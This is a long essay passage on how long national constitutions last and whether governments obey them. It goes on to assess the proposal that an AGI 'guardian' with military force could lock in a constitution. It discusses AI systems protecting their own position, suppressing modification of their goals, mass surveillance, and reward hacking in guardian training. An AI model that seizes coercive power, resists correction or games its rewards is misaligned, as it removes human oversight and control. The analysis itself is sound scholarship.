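Tsebelis and Nardi (2016), in *A Long Constitution is a (Positively) Bad Constitution*, argue that detail does harm. They studied members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and found longer constitutions were harder to amend but were amended more often. Politicians seldom attempt a difficult amendment without a strong reason, so Tsebelis and Nardi infer that long constitutions contain rules that hurt the country. In *When more is less*, they give the example of Greece, whose constitution forbids the privatisation of universities. When the euro crisis forced southern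 European governments to restructure their spending, clauses like this ruled out some of their options.

Tsebelis extended the test to 100 democracies in *Time Inconsistency and Other Correlates of Constitutional Length*. He estimated how often each country would amend its constitution if only the strictness of its rules mattered, and compared this with how often it did:

time inconsistency = actual amendment rate − expected amendment rate

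Longer constitutions have higher time inconsistency, but length accounts for only 8% of the variation between countries. Countries with longer constitutions also tend to have lower income per head and more corruption. When Tsebelis controls for corruption, the link between length and income disappears. He suggests that special interests may have captured the drafters and had their privileges written in, in which case the length would be a symptom of corruption that existed from the start. Alternatively, honest drafters may have written long texts to keep such interests out.

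The political scientist Adam Brown has better evidence, from twenty years of data on American states. States with longer constitutional texts later had lower incomes, higher unemployment and more inequality, while economic performance did not predict the later length of the text. This makes it less likely that bad performance causes long constitutions, although some third factor could still cause both.

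Detailed constitutions could both last longer and have worse effects. A group that benefits from a clause will defend it even if the clause harms the rest of the country, so giving groups a stake may preserve bad rules along with good ones. Frequent amendment may also help these constitutions survive. Details go out of date quickly, but politicians who keep correcting them have less reason to replace the whole constitution. The 2007 model can't rule this out, because it accounts for how easy the rules make it to amend a constitution, but not for how often politicians do so.

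### Constitutional courts

Most modern constitutions allow constitutional review, in which judges can strike down laws that conflict with the text. In the 2007 model, constitutional review has a hazard ratio of 0.57, with a rough 95% range of 0.43 to 0.75. If the hazard is constant, that ratio would lengthen a median lifespan of 19 years to 33.

Courts might have this effect by enforcing the constitution against a government that breaks it, or by reinterpreting it so that a government has no need to replace it. The difference matters to anyone who wants a founding settlement to last, because enforcement preserves the settlement but reinterpretation can change it even when the text stays the same.

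The model can't separate these explanations because it records only whether the constitution gives some court the power of review. A court that never rules against the government counts the same as one that often does. Elkins and colleagues classed review as a form of adaptability, which shows they mainly had reinterpretation in mind. They also tested whether constitutions last longer in common-law countries, where judges are thought to adapt the law to practice more readily, and found no clear effect. That is slight evidence against the reinterpretation explanation, but they doubted from the start that legal tradition was a good measure of reinterpretation.

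If constitutional review helps constitutions last because judges can reinterpret them, it should help most where amendment is hard. Tsebelis (2017) notes in *The Time Inconsistency of Long Constitutions* that judges have more freedom to interpret a rigid constitution because politicians can't easily overrule them by changing the text. Couto and colleagues likewise expect pressure for a new constitution to persist where amendment is difficult and the court isn't independent enough to reinterpret the old one. If review helps because courts enforce the constitution, it should help most where judges are independent, whether or not amendment is easy. Testing either prediction would require a model in which the effect of review can vary between countries, but the 2007 model uses a single ratio for all of them.

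Other evidence suggests that reinterpretation by courts can help a constitution last. In the cases that Versteeg and colleagues studied, only one attempt to have a court reinterpret a term limit failed, and a president who wins that way can leave the constitution in force. American courts have also kept a rigid text workable by reinterpreting it.

The case for reinterpretation is far from conclusive, because successful enforcement is hard to observe. A president who expects to lose in court may never try to break the rules. Governments that accept constitutional review may also have kept their constitutions without it. If so, neither reinterpretation nor enforcement explains the whole 0.57.

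In India, judges reinterpreted the constitution to enforce it. Parliament can amend most provisions with two-thirds of the votes cast in each house, as long as those votes are also a majority of the house's total membership, and no provision is explicitly unamendable. The 2009 book rates this procedure as close to ideal for survival. In 1973, in *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala*, the Supreme Court ruled seven to six that parliament's power to amend the constitution does not allow it to destroy the constitution's "basic structure", a phrase that does not appear in the text. Judges have never given a complete list of what the phrase covers, but they have included free elections, secularism and judicial review.

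The Court soon used the doctrine against the government. In 1975, after a lower court had annulled Indira Gandhi's election to parliament, her party passed an amendment that placed the prime minister's election beyond legal challenge. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the amendment, although it upheld her election on other grounds. Parliament responded in 1976 with an amendment declaring that its power to amend the constitution was unlimited. The Court struck down that declaration in 1980.

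India's constitution is still in force after 76 years, although blocking amendments could have made replacing it more tempting. Perhaps it has lasted because nearly everything outside the basic structure remains easy to amend. Its survival doesn't prove that the judges saved it. In 1976, during the emergency, the same court ruled that people detained by the government had no right to challenge their detention, and it was the voters who removed Gandhi in 1977. Judges also can't use the doctrine to stop a ruler who discards the constitution altogether, because their authority comes from that constitution.

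## Whether constitutions that survive are obeyed and govern well

The lifespan data record a constitution's formal status, not whether the government follows it, so they count India's constitution as in force throughout the emergency of 1975–77.

Roznai criticised the 2009 book by Elkins and his co-authors, objecting that a constitution can be stable and still ineffective. Governments ignore some texts wholly or in part, and other texts increase a ruler's power instead of limiting it. Roznai thought lawyers would find it more useful to know how long effective constitutions last.

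Elkins and colleagues had already considered this in their 2006 draft. They could have dated a constitution's death from when it stopped having any practical effect, but they couldn't measure practical effect for every country since 1789. In their book, they argue that constitutional texts are worth studying even if some are ignored in practice. A neglected text can also become important later. They point out that Mexico's 1917 constitution didn't match the country's politics until the 1940s, and it didn't bring real political competition until it was amended in the 1990s.

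This is a good reason to study texts, but it doesn't fully answer Roznai's objection. A ruler who can safely ignore a constitution has no need to replace it. Some features that seem to help constitutions survive may therefore just make them easy to ignore.

### Measuring compliance

Constitutional compliance is the degree to which a government does what its constitution says. The most thorough measure is *The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database*, from the project Economics of Constitutional Compliance. Jerg Gutmann, Katarzyna Metelska-Szaniawska and Stefan Voigt introduced it in a 2024 article, and it covers 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. It tracks fourteen rules in four areas:

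| Area | Rules |
|---|---|
| Property rights and the rule of law | Private property, judicial independence, equality before the law, rule of law |
| Political rights | Freedom of association, freedom of assembly, right to form parties |
| Civil rights | Free media, free speech, free movement, religious freedom |
| Basic human rights | Right to life, freedom from slavery, protection from torture |

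Data on which rules each constitution contains come from the Comparative Constitutions Project. Data on practice come from Varieties of Democracy, which asks thousands of country experts to rate political institutions, usually on a five-point scale. Gutmann and his co-authors count a government as following a rule if its rating is in the top two categories. If several ratings bear on one rule, such as the independence of the highest court and of lower courts, all of them must be in the top two.

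A rule in the constitution scores 1 if the government follows it and 0 if the government doesn't. A rule that isn't in the constitution scores 0.5 whatever the government does. The database combines the scores within each area, giving more weight to rules that are typical of the area, and averages the four areas' scores. It then rescales the result to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

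Four invented countries show how this works, using a plain average of the fourteen scores:

| Country | Rules in the constitution | Rules followed | Average score | Share of promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | – | 0.50 | – |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| C | 14 | 10 | 0.71 | 71% |
| D | 14 | 6 | 0.43 | 43% |

C scores higher than B, although C's government breaks four of its constitution's promises and B's government breaks none. D scores lower than A, whose constitution makes no promises. The database also includes the measure in the last column. Across real countries the two measures correlate at 0.92, so the choice between them seldom matters much.

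A bigger limitation is that none of the fourteen rules covers term limits, the conduct of elections or the division of powers between president and legislature, which are the rules ambitious executives most often want to escape.

### Levels and trends

Compliance with constitutions has risen since 1900, mostly around 1990, at the end of the Cold War. The rise was steepest in the Americas. Most countries scored low in the 1950s and 1970s, but countries now fall into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. By 2020 Europe had the highest average, and Africa and Asia had the lowest. According to the website of the ECC-project, the research project behind the database, Denmark and Norway follow their constitutions in detail, while Pakistan, Russia and Zimbabwe keep only a few of their constitutional promises. Compliance has fallen in recent years in Poland, Hungary and the United States.

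The long-term rise depends on the measure. Varieties of Democracy also asks its experts directly whether the executive respects the constitution, and their answers show no such rise. The experts also rate China above the United States. Gutmann and his co-authors suspect that the experts are too generous to dictatorships. Or the experts may have different rules in mind, since a government whose constitution gives it sweeping powers can follow many of its provisions while violating the rights in the same document.

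Compliance correlates at 0.72 with democracy and at only 0.26 with income per head. Some of the correlation with democracy is built into the measure, since a country can score near the top only by respecting nearly all fourteen rights, and a country that does so is almost certainly a democracy.

Constitutional design seems to matter too. Governments comply more when the constitution allows a head of state or government to be dismissed for violating it. Neither the constitution's length nor a requirement that leaders swear to uphold it makes a clear difference.

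### New constitutions and amendments

Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt (2025), in *Can new constitutions tighten the reins?*, used the database to test whether changing a constitution makes a government more likely to follow it. Compliance might rise because rulers remove the limits they dislike, leaving ones that are easier to obey, or because the publicity around a new constitution makes violations riskier. It could also fall if a government under pressure from protesters or foreign donors writes in promises it doesn't intend to keep.

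In a 2024 draft of the study, Gutmann and colleagues compared compliance in each of the five years before and after a constitutional change, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year. These are the estimated changes in compliance around the adoption of a new constitution:

| Year | Change in compliance during that year |
|---|---|
| Two years before | −0.010 |
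| One year before | −0.024 |
| Year of adoption | −0.042 |
| One year after | +0.061 |
| Two years after | +0.017 |
| Three years after | −0.010 |
| Four years after | +0.001 |
| Five years after | −0.004 |

Only the gain of 0.061 is clearly different from zero. Gutmann and colleagues call it sizable and note that it lasts for several years, but if the draft uses the database's standard scale, it is only about 6% of a standard deviation. The changes in the table also add up to −0.011, because compliance tends to fall a little before and during the adoption of a new constitution, and the later gain roughly makes up for this. The falls are estimated too imprecisely to prove that the gain is only a recovery, but the estimates don't show compliance ending up higher than it was three years before adoption.

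Amendments have even less effect. The model shows a rise of 0.012 in the year of an amendment and a fall of 0.010 three years later.

The rise in compliance doesn't seem to come from governments promising less, since new constitutions contain on average over one more of the fourteen rules than the old ones did. But some of the measured rise could come from new constitutions adding rules that governments already followed. If a government already allows free speech and a new constitution adds a right to it, the score for that rule goes from 0.5 to 1 although nothing has changed in practice.

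The political setting matters more than the new text. In the draft, countries that were autocracies after the constitutional change showed no significant improvement. Countries that were democracies both before and after it had already been improving and continued at about the same pace. Only countries that were becoming democratic departed from their earlier trend. The estimated effect of becoming a democracy was 0.202, about three times that of adopting a new constitution.

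The study appeared in *Public Choice* in 2026. Its 2025 version covers 171 countries from 1951 to 2020 and finds lasting improvements in democracies and small, short-lived ones elsewhere. The finding is plausible, but the effect of a new constitution is hard to separate from that of the political change that produced it.

New constitutions also don't reliably lead to more democracy. Eisenstadt and colleagues examined constitutions from 1974–2011. According to the Polity score, democracy increased in 73 cases and fell or stayed the same in 45. According to the Unified Democracy Score, it increased in 51 and fell in 72.

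These results make it harder to use lifespan as a measure of success. If replacing a constitution improves compliance in democracies, then some of the constitutions recorded as ending in the lifespan data were replaced by ones that governments followed more closely.

### Whether long life is a good sign

Elkins and colleagues believe it is good, on balance, for constitutions to last. They argue that institutions take time to develop and that citizens need time to learn what the constitution requires before they can defend it. Frequent replacement gives politicians repeated chances to write rules that suit themselves. An old constitution can also help hold an ethnically divided country together by giving its citizens a shared symbol.

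Some of the evidence links long-lived constitutions to better outcomes. In the 2009 book, they are associated with higher income per head, more democracy, greater political stability and fewer crises. In the 2007 paper, Elkins and colleagues found that foreign direct investment between 1970 and 2000 averaged $1.54 billion a year in countries whose constitutions had lasted more than seventeen years, and $0.38 billion in the rest. Investment increased with a constitution's age only until it was about fifty years old.

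Elkins and colleagues warn against reading any of this as cause and effect. Wealth and peace may keep a constitution alive, rather than result from it, and whatever brings down a democracy may also bring down its constitution. The investment comparison is weaker still because it uses dollars, not shares of national income. The United States has both a very old constitution and a very large economy, so it alone raises the first average a great deal.

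Elkins and his co-authors are more confident that stable democracies need durable constitutions, and observe that France is one of the few countries to have stayed democratic while replacing its constitution periodically. But life expectancies in the 2009 book differ only modestly, at 21 years in democracies and 15 under authoritarian rule. Suppose that equal numbers of constitutions began under each, that the yearly risk stayed constant and that no country changed its system. After fifty years, about 9% of the democratic constitutions and 4% of the authoritarian ones would be left, so more than a quarter of the survivors would belong to authoritarian states. An old constitution is therefore only modest evidence that a country is democratic. Roznai thought that Elkins and his co-authors gave too little weight to the distinction between democratic and authoritarian constitutions, since nobody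 should want a dictator's constitution to last.

Compliance may be a better sign than age of whether a country is well governed, though the evidence is preliminary. *Economic consequences of respecting and violating constitutions revisited* (Metelska-Szaniawska, Lewczuk and Mętrak, 2025) identifies 117 jumps in compliance, counting only those that exceeded one standard deviation of the country's own scores since 1960 and lasted for five years. Income per head was about 6% higher than otherwise expected five to nine years after a jump, and about 14% higher after twenty to twenty-four years, with a rough 95% range of 4% to 26%.

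Many of these jumps came when countries were becoming democratic, so democracy could be responsible for the growth. Metelska-Szaniawska and colleagues tried to account for this by repeating a second analysis with controls for democracy, type of regime and population. But the results with and without these controls are identical to the last digit, so one of the two tables in the conference draft is almost certainly a copying error. Until they correct it, the study can't show that compliance has an economic benefit separate from that of democracy.

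Endurance and compliance may also affect each other. Gutmann and colleagues report Elkins's finding that, among Latin American presidents since 1860, those who overstayed their terms were much more likely than others to draft a new constitution. Elkins suggests that violations lead to new constitutions, and that this turnover makes further violations easier. If so, a constitution's survival is partly a sign that it has been obeyed, at least where rulers who break the rules usually rewrite them afterwards.

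### Chile's 1980 constitution

A constitution's survival can reveal little about how a country is governed. Chile's military government commissioned a constitution that took effect seven years after Pinochet's coup and reserved some Senate seats for appointed members. That constitution is still in force, but Chile returned to democracy in 1990, and amendments had removed the appointed senators by 2006.

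In the lifespan data, Chile has a single constitution that has lasted more than forty years without interruption. But Metelska-Szaniawska and colleagues list Chile among ten countries that made a large and lasting jump in compliance in 1990. Chile did so without adopting a new constitution, which supports the finding that democratisation has a stronger effect on compliance than a new constitution does.

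The survival of Chile's constitution also doesn't mean that Chileans approve of it. In 2020 almost four-fifths of voters chose to have a new one written, but voters then rejected one draft in 2022 and another in 2023. The old constitution survived because its opponents could not agree on a replacement.

Chile also shows that compliance isn't enough to make a constitution good. If Pinochet's government had followed every clause of the original text, Chile would still have been under military rule, though that rule would have been more predictable. Nicaragua is a more recent example. Oancea reports that its 2025 constitutional reform eliminated checks and balances and made the courts and legislature subordinate to the executive. A president there can now control the courts without violating the constitution. If the reform also removed the guarantee of judicial independence, Nicaragua's score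 for that rule would rise from 0 to 0.5.

### Texts that nobody has fully enforced

An AI guardian would be meant to enforce an entire constitution all the time, and the historical record contains no clear example of this. Even a perfect score in the compliance database would not be an example, because a country can receive one despite occasional violations. A government that generally allows peaceful protests but occasionally bans one arbitrarily still counts as respecting freedom of assembly.

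Many constitutions have lasted while rulers applied only parts of them. Mexico's governments kept to the one-term limit on presidents for decades while the country lacked real political competition. If they had been forced to honour every clause of the 1917 constitution, Mexico might have become democratic much sooner, or its rulers might have replaced the constitution within a few years. The constitution's long life doesn't show which would have happened, because the rulers were never forced to apply all of it.

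The estimates of what helps constitutions last have the same limitation. In the 2007 model, for instance, longer constitutions tended to survive longer, perhaps partly because rulers will tolerate a long list of commitments if nobody makes them honour all of it. The compliance data are some evidence against this explanation, since governments don't seem to follow long constitutions any less than short ones. But these estimates all come from clauses that a government could break in an emergency, and such a clause constrains it less than one it can never break.

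Norway is the best evidence that a country can follow its constitution closely and keep it for a long time. But its governments mostly want to follow it, and parliament amends the text often enough to keep it acceptable. An AI guardian would matter most where a government wanted to break the rules and could not change them, and there is no record of a constitution surviving for decades under those conditions.

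## How an AI guardian would work, and which causes of death it would remove

No government has ever been physically unable to break its own constitution, so the argument that an AI guardian could enforce one permanently is based on a description of how the guardian would work, not on precedent. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the argument for institutions with any goal, and MacAskill's essay for Forethought applies it to constitutions.

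### Four steps

MacAskill imagines a hegemon, meaning a country, company, alliance or world government that dominates everyone else militarily. If it wanted to lock in a constitution, it could:

- align an AGI, meaning give it the intended goal, so that it understands the constitution and aims to enforce it;
- give the AGI the power to do so;
- store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in several places;
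- reload the original AGI to check that the systems doing the daily enforcement, whose weights change as they learn, still have their original goals.

The second step supplies the outside enforcer that constitutions have always lacked. In the version where people still govern, the military and police rely on machines designed to obey the constitution. These machines consult the AGI when the constitution's meaning is in dispute, and they watch for anyone trying to build armed machines that would not obey it. If a president told them to close parliament, they would not carry out the order.

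A guardian with its own force wouldn't depend on citizens expecting one another to resist. In the decision tree that Elkins and colleagues use, the guardian would make punishment for violating the constitution nearly certain, so most executives should choose to obey.

An AI guardian would need force, but not the level of ability described in *Superintelligence*. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) proposes a small-scale constitution for AI agents in buildings. Its entrenched rules bind every agent, and separate machinery enforces them. In electronic institutions, by contrast, the paper says a penalty works only on agents that value something the institution controls. Constitutional courts have a similar weakness, because a president with a loyal army may need nothing from them. The paper also acknowledges that a constitution will be fallible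 if the checker enforcing it is.

MacAskill compares the fourth step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the American constitution means. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, he adds that the ghosts' views would be decisive. Judges could then no longer reinterpret the constitution, which is the main way the United States Constitution has adapted.

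### Copies, votes and resets

The third step relies on error correction, a standard technique in computing. The simplest form is to keep several copies of the same data and, where they differ, go with the majority. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of an error at a given point. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two have the error, and the chance of that is

3p²(1 − p) + p³, with p = 0.01

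or about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with less storage.

The same method also works for errors in calculations. An institution can break a long calculation into parts, run each part on several machines, and pass the most common result to the next part. Finnveden and colleagues note that the total work for a calculation with *w* operations grows in proportion to *w* log *w*. Going from a trillion operations to a trillion trillion would therefore only double the number of times each operation has to be repeated.

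These methods assume that errors occur independently in each copy. This is reasonable for small hardware faults, but a meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it. Storing copies around the world solves this problem, leaving only worldwide catastrophes and deliberate attacks as threats.

Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. That is about one in a million per year, roughly 36,000 times lower than the yearly risk that a constitution will end. But at that rate, the chance of surviving a million years is only 37%, so their claim of millions of years depends on an AI-run society being much sturdier than a human one. They argue that it would be, since AI systems don't catch diseases and could use nuclear power or stored energy if dust blocked the sun.

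Error correction preserves the guardian's weights, but the guardian also has to apply the constitution to new cases. For an important decision, the institution could load many copies of the original AGI, give each a different summary of the facts, let them discuss the case and take a majority vote. For routine work, it could frequently reset each system to a tested state. Voting removes errors that differ randomly from copy to copy, but it doesn't help if the same argument misleads every copy.

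A guardian may also need to approve its successors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a chain of guarantees in which each AI system refuses to help build a successor that lacks the same guarantee. It warns that this would deliberately suppress the ability to modify an AI system's goals, which is often thought necessary to reduce the risk of accidents. The same method could also lock in malicious principles.

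### What the argument assumes

*AGI and Lock-in* assumes that someone has found a reliable way to align AI systems. Finnveden and colleagues think solving a fairly easy version of this problem would be enough. The AI would need only human-level ability and approximately right values. An AI that prevents the use of weapons of mass destruction, for example, could misjudge a few borderline cases and still stop every flagrant one. The alignment methods could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban rivals.

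Approximately correct values are less reassuring in an AI that guards a constitution, because rulers often attack constitutions through borderline cases. In 2024, Togo changed its system of government through what looked like an amendment but in effect broke with the existing constitution. A guardian that was reliable only in flagrant cases might have allowed it.

The institution must also have uncontested military and economic dominance, be able to produce any number of reliably aligned AI agents, and try to keep its coercive power for as long as possible. A guardian that followed the constitution faithfully but did nothing to protect its own position wouldn't meet the last condition.

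Dominance would require some surveillance. In the most extreme version that Finnveden and colleagues consider, a separate AGI watches each person. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. They report that computing prices have historically fallen 6- to 300-fold each decade. At the slowest rate, the same hardware would cost about $2,400 a year after two decades.

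They expect that much less surveillance would be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack that a decentralised world could survive might be disastrous if one system held all the power.

They consider their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, but are somewhat less sure that AI systems would keep pursuing the goals they were given. They know of no credible objection to total stability but can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

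All of this concerns feasibility rather than likelihood. MacAskill thinks a hegemon is reasonably likely to emerge in the decades after AGI, but in Forethought's summary he writes that he is "not very confident" that developments such as AGI-enforced institutions will occur.

### Why past states were unstable

Finnveden and colleagues argue that past instability is weak evidence about a future with AGI, because its main causes could disappear. They discuss four of these causes and don't claim that the list is complete.

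**Foreign intervention.** Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost the Second World War. Outsiders can also destabilise a state without invading it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Neither could happen under a world government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) likewise argues that a global government's constitution could last extremely long because it would have no competition from other states.

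Foreign occupation accounts for about 7% of recorded endings of constitutions, so eliminating it alone would raise the median lifespan only from 19 years to about 20. Also removing the influence of neighbours' new constitutions would increase the gain somewhat.

**Ageing and death.** Leaders die and their successors have other ideas, whereas an AI system could run indefinitely. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Anders Sandberg estimates that eliminating ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

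In Elkins and colleagues' model, ordinary changes of leader don't raise the risk that a constitution will be replaced, though some new constitutions do follow one. They mention Jordan's, adopted after King Abdullah was assassinated in 1951, and the Soviet constitutions of 1936 and 1977. Many constitutions end because a ruler wants to stay in power, so a ruler who never died might not protect the constitution any better.

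**Technological and social change.** Agriculture favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism to spread. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such changes overturn a political order only when rival groups start out roughly equal. A coalition that already dominated and had as many loyal AI systems as it wanted wouldn't lose its position because a new technology suited someone else's values better.

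Even so, technology can make a constitution unsuitable without strengthening anyone's rivals. A guardian could keep the outdated constitution in force, but people would have to live under it.

**Internal rebellion.** Some rebellions succeed because soldiers or security forces join them or stand aside, and others succeed even though the state's supporters resist. Automating the army and police would prevent the first kind, and a large enough advantage in power over the rebels would prevent the second. This matters for constitutions because a coup more than doubles the risk that one will end.

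The list leaves out the most familiar threat to a constitution, a government that breaks its own rules. Finnveden and colleagues ask why governments fall, and a government doesn't fall when its president discards the constitution to stay in office. In MacAskill's version, the armed machines would stop such a president only because they obey the constitution. If they obeyed the president instead, automation would make constitutions more fragile, because a ruler would no longer need the cooperation of human soldiers.

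### What a guardian would remove

The table compares these sources of instability with the three main ways constitutions end: rulers break them, political groups agree to replace them, or they disappear with the state. It assumes the guardian works as intended.

| How the constitution ends | Likely sources of instability | Guardian in one state | Guardian with worldwide dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
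| Broken by the sitting ruler | Social change, succession, or none of the four | Removes | Removes |
| Broken by new rulers after a coup or revolution | Internal rebellion, sometimes with foreign help | Removes or greatly reduces | Removes |
| Replaced by agreement | Technological and social change, new generations | Leaves, unless it suppresses the agreement | Leaves, unless it suppresses the agreement |
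| Lost through conquest | Foreign intervention | Reduces at most | Removes |
| Lost when the state merges or breaks up | Social change, foreign intervention | Reduces, if it blocks the change | Removes, if it blocks secession |

A guardian in a single country would still face the risk of invasion. MacAskill says that individual countries could install their own guardians, but that lock-in would last indefinitely only if the country became the global hegemon or could hold a stable share of world power. Countries might hold a stable share through treaties that AI systems enforce on both sides. They could also be safe if defence became permanently easier than attack, though he notes that past periods of strong defence have all been temporary.

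A reader commenting on Forethought's summary asked whether several such institutions with conflicting values would fight, leaving natural selection to determine which survived. If they did, the constitution whose guardian was best at war would survive, whatever its founders had intended. Treaties or strong defences might prevent this, but a guardian can't supply either by itself.

A country's agreement to replace its constitution is a harder problem for a guardian, because superior force doesn't solve it. Couto and colleagues report that 14 of 18 Latin American countries have replaced their constitutions at least once since the region's military regimes fell. A guardian installed under military rule would have had to decide whether to allow each replacement. The constitution wouldn't be permanent if the guardian yielded, but refusing would mean using force against the people whose agreement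 had made the constitution legitimate.

*Superintelligence and Law* warns that perfect enforcement by AI agents could obstruct legal reform. For example, a guardian loyal to the Articles of Confederation would have enforced the rule of unanimous consent and stopped the new government from taking office in 1789. Madison and Hamilton, whose ghosts MacAskill would consult, both helped break that rule.

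### How much longer a constitution would last

Suppose that a guardian removes a share *s* of a constitution's yearly hazard and leaves the rest unchanged. If the hazard is constant, the historical median of nineteen years, from Elkins and colleagues, becomes

19 / (1 − s)

| Share of hazard removed | Median lifespan in years | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
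| None | 19 | 2.6% | Effectively zero |
| 50% | 38 | 16% | About 1 in 80 million |
| 90% | 190 | 69% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 1,900 | 96% | 69% |
| 99.9% | 19,000 | 99.6% | 96% |

Most of the gain in a constitution's lifespan comes from removing the last few per cent of the risk. A guardian that eliminated nine-tenths of the historical risk would achieve a great deal, but its constitution would probably still end within two centuries.

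To have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, a constitution would need a yearly hazard of −ln(0.9)/1,000, or about 0.000105. That is 346 times lower than the historical rate of 0.0365, so the guardian would need to remove 99.7% of the hazard. For the same chance of lasting a million years, the hazard would have to be 346,000 times lower than the historical rate.

Suppose a guardian in one state prevented every cause of death except foreign occupation and agreed replacement. These account for roughly 7% and 10% of endings, so about 17% of the original risk would remain. The constitution would then have a median lifespan of about 110 years. Its yearly risk of ending would be about 6 per 1,000, close to the rate for constitutions that have already lasted a hundred years without AI.

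If the guardian dominated the whole world, constitutions would end only when they were replaced by agreement, and their median lifespan would rise to 190 years. To extend it much further, the guardian would have to suppress those agreements too. Both shares used to calculate these medians are rough estimates, so the medians are very uncertain.

The formula also assumes that the causes are independent, so that blocking one leaves the others unchanged. History gives reasons to doubt this. Negretto argues that constitutions are likely to be replaced when politicians can't change them through amendment or judicial interpretation. If a guardian blocked replacement too, the pressure for change might lead to sabotage, secession or an appeal to a foreign power.

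If a fraction *f* of the endings that the guardian blocks happen anyway by another route, the median becomes

19 / (1 − s(1 − f))

If a tenth of the blocked hazard returns by other routes (*f* = 0.1), a guardian that blocks 99% of the original hazard gives a constitution a median lifespan of 174 years, compared with 1,900 if none returns. Even a guardian that blocked all of the original hazard would raise the median only to 190 years. To reach a thousand years, it would also have to stop nearly all of the displaced hazard.

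Assuming a constant hazard understates survival over long periods, because the risk falls as constitutions age. If a guardian cuts the hazard by the same proportion s at every age, the new survival curve is the old one raised to the power of (1 − s). Two of the 37 constitutions from 1789–1814 (5.4%) have lasted two hundred years. Removing 90% of the hazard would raise that share to 0.054^0.1, or 75%, compared with 48% under the constant-hazard formula.

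A country able to build a guardian would probably also be richer and more stable than average. If its constitution started with the same risk as constitutions more than a hundred years old, about 5 per 1,000 each year, a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years would require making that risk about 48 times lower, rather than 346 times lower. That is much easier, but it still means removing 98% of the risk. These calculations exclude failures of the guardian itself.

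### Whether history is the right comparison

MacAskill accepts that civilisation has been in constant flux, but argues that the flux could end, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. The analogy shows only that this is possible. He expects it to happen because advanced technology would give people control they have so far lacked over what happens after they die, and would reduce the surprises that upset their plans.

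Finnveden and colleagues add a statistical argument. If society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, the probability of having entered one would reach 50% after about 700 years. This is a reason to expect that some arrangement will eventually last, but not that it will be the first constitution with an AI guardian.

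MacAskill also argues that a government doesn't need permanent stability at the start. It might secure its position for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seven of these periods would cover more than a thousand years. If each had a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven would be 48%. A 90% chance overall would require a success rate of about 98.5% in each period.

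Those odds look far more attainable than a 346-fold reduction in hazard, but they assume that each period is no more dangerous than the last, despite being twice as long. That requires the yearly risk to halve every time, which still has to be shown. Old constitutions do seem to have a lower risk than young ones, but perhaps only because the fragile ones have already ended.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe The Future*, the economist Robin Hanson disputes the idea that AI would make stability easy. MacAskill had emphasised that AI systems could be immortal. Hanson replies that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal too, yet their values often change a great deal. He adds that software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". He also thinks that immortal powers could compete indefinitely. He finds only one scenario remotely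 capable of producing a single dominant power, in which an AI system very quickly outstrips everyone else, and he considers it unlikely.

*AGI and Lock-in*, published the following year, answers part of this. Firms and nations change partly because new people keep joining them, while an institution that ran on AI could reset its AI members to an earlier state. No single AI system would need to pull ahead, since most of the world's major powers could agree to set up the institution together. Such an agreement would be unprecedented, however, which makes Hanson's doubts about dominance harder to answer. It is feasible if enough powers want it, but that doesn't make it likely that they will.

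Hanson also doubts that AI systems would keep their values neatly separate from everything else they learn. His comparison with software is useful for constitutions too. Perfect copying doesn't stop a program from failing when the systems around it change, and it wouldn't stop parts of a constitution from becoming outdated, as Germany's railway articles did even though nobody had altered them.

Future constitutions could fail even faster than the historical rate. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the social and technological changes that cause wars and shifts in power, making both more frequent. If the pressures on constitutions came ten times as fast, the median lifespan without a guardian would be under two years. A guardian would then have to cut the hazard about 3,460-fold to give a constitution a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years.

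The record of past constitutions is probably a better guide to how often constitutions are threatened than to how often a guardian would fail. According to a figure quoted by Law & Liberty, the median country faces violent political change about once every eight years, which would mean 125 episodes in a thousand years. To have a 90% chance of surviving them all, a guardian could have no more than about a 1 in 1,200 chance of failing in each. If it prevented nine-tenths of these episodes, its chance of failing in each of the rest could be as high as about 1 in 120.

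## How long an AI guardian itself would stay faithful

A guardian that survived every crisis could still fail in normal times. Its developers might have trained it on the wrong goal, its goal or its reading of the constitution might gradually change, or the people who maintain it might alter it or replace it with one that behaves differently. The historical data can't tell us how likely these failures are, because no past constitution depended on a machine. Today's AI systems are better evidence, since their developers also try to make them follow written rules, though none is used for anything much like a guardian's task.

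### Training on the wrong goal

Developers train an advanced AI system, partly by rewarding it for succeeding at many tasks, instead of writing its goal into it directly. The system may therefore learn something other than what they intended. If cheating earns the reward, the system learns to cheat, which is known as reward hacking. A guardian trained on practice disputes and scored by human judges might learn to write rulings that judges find convincing instead of rulings that follow the constitution.

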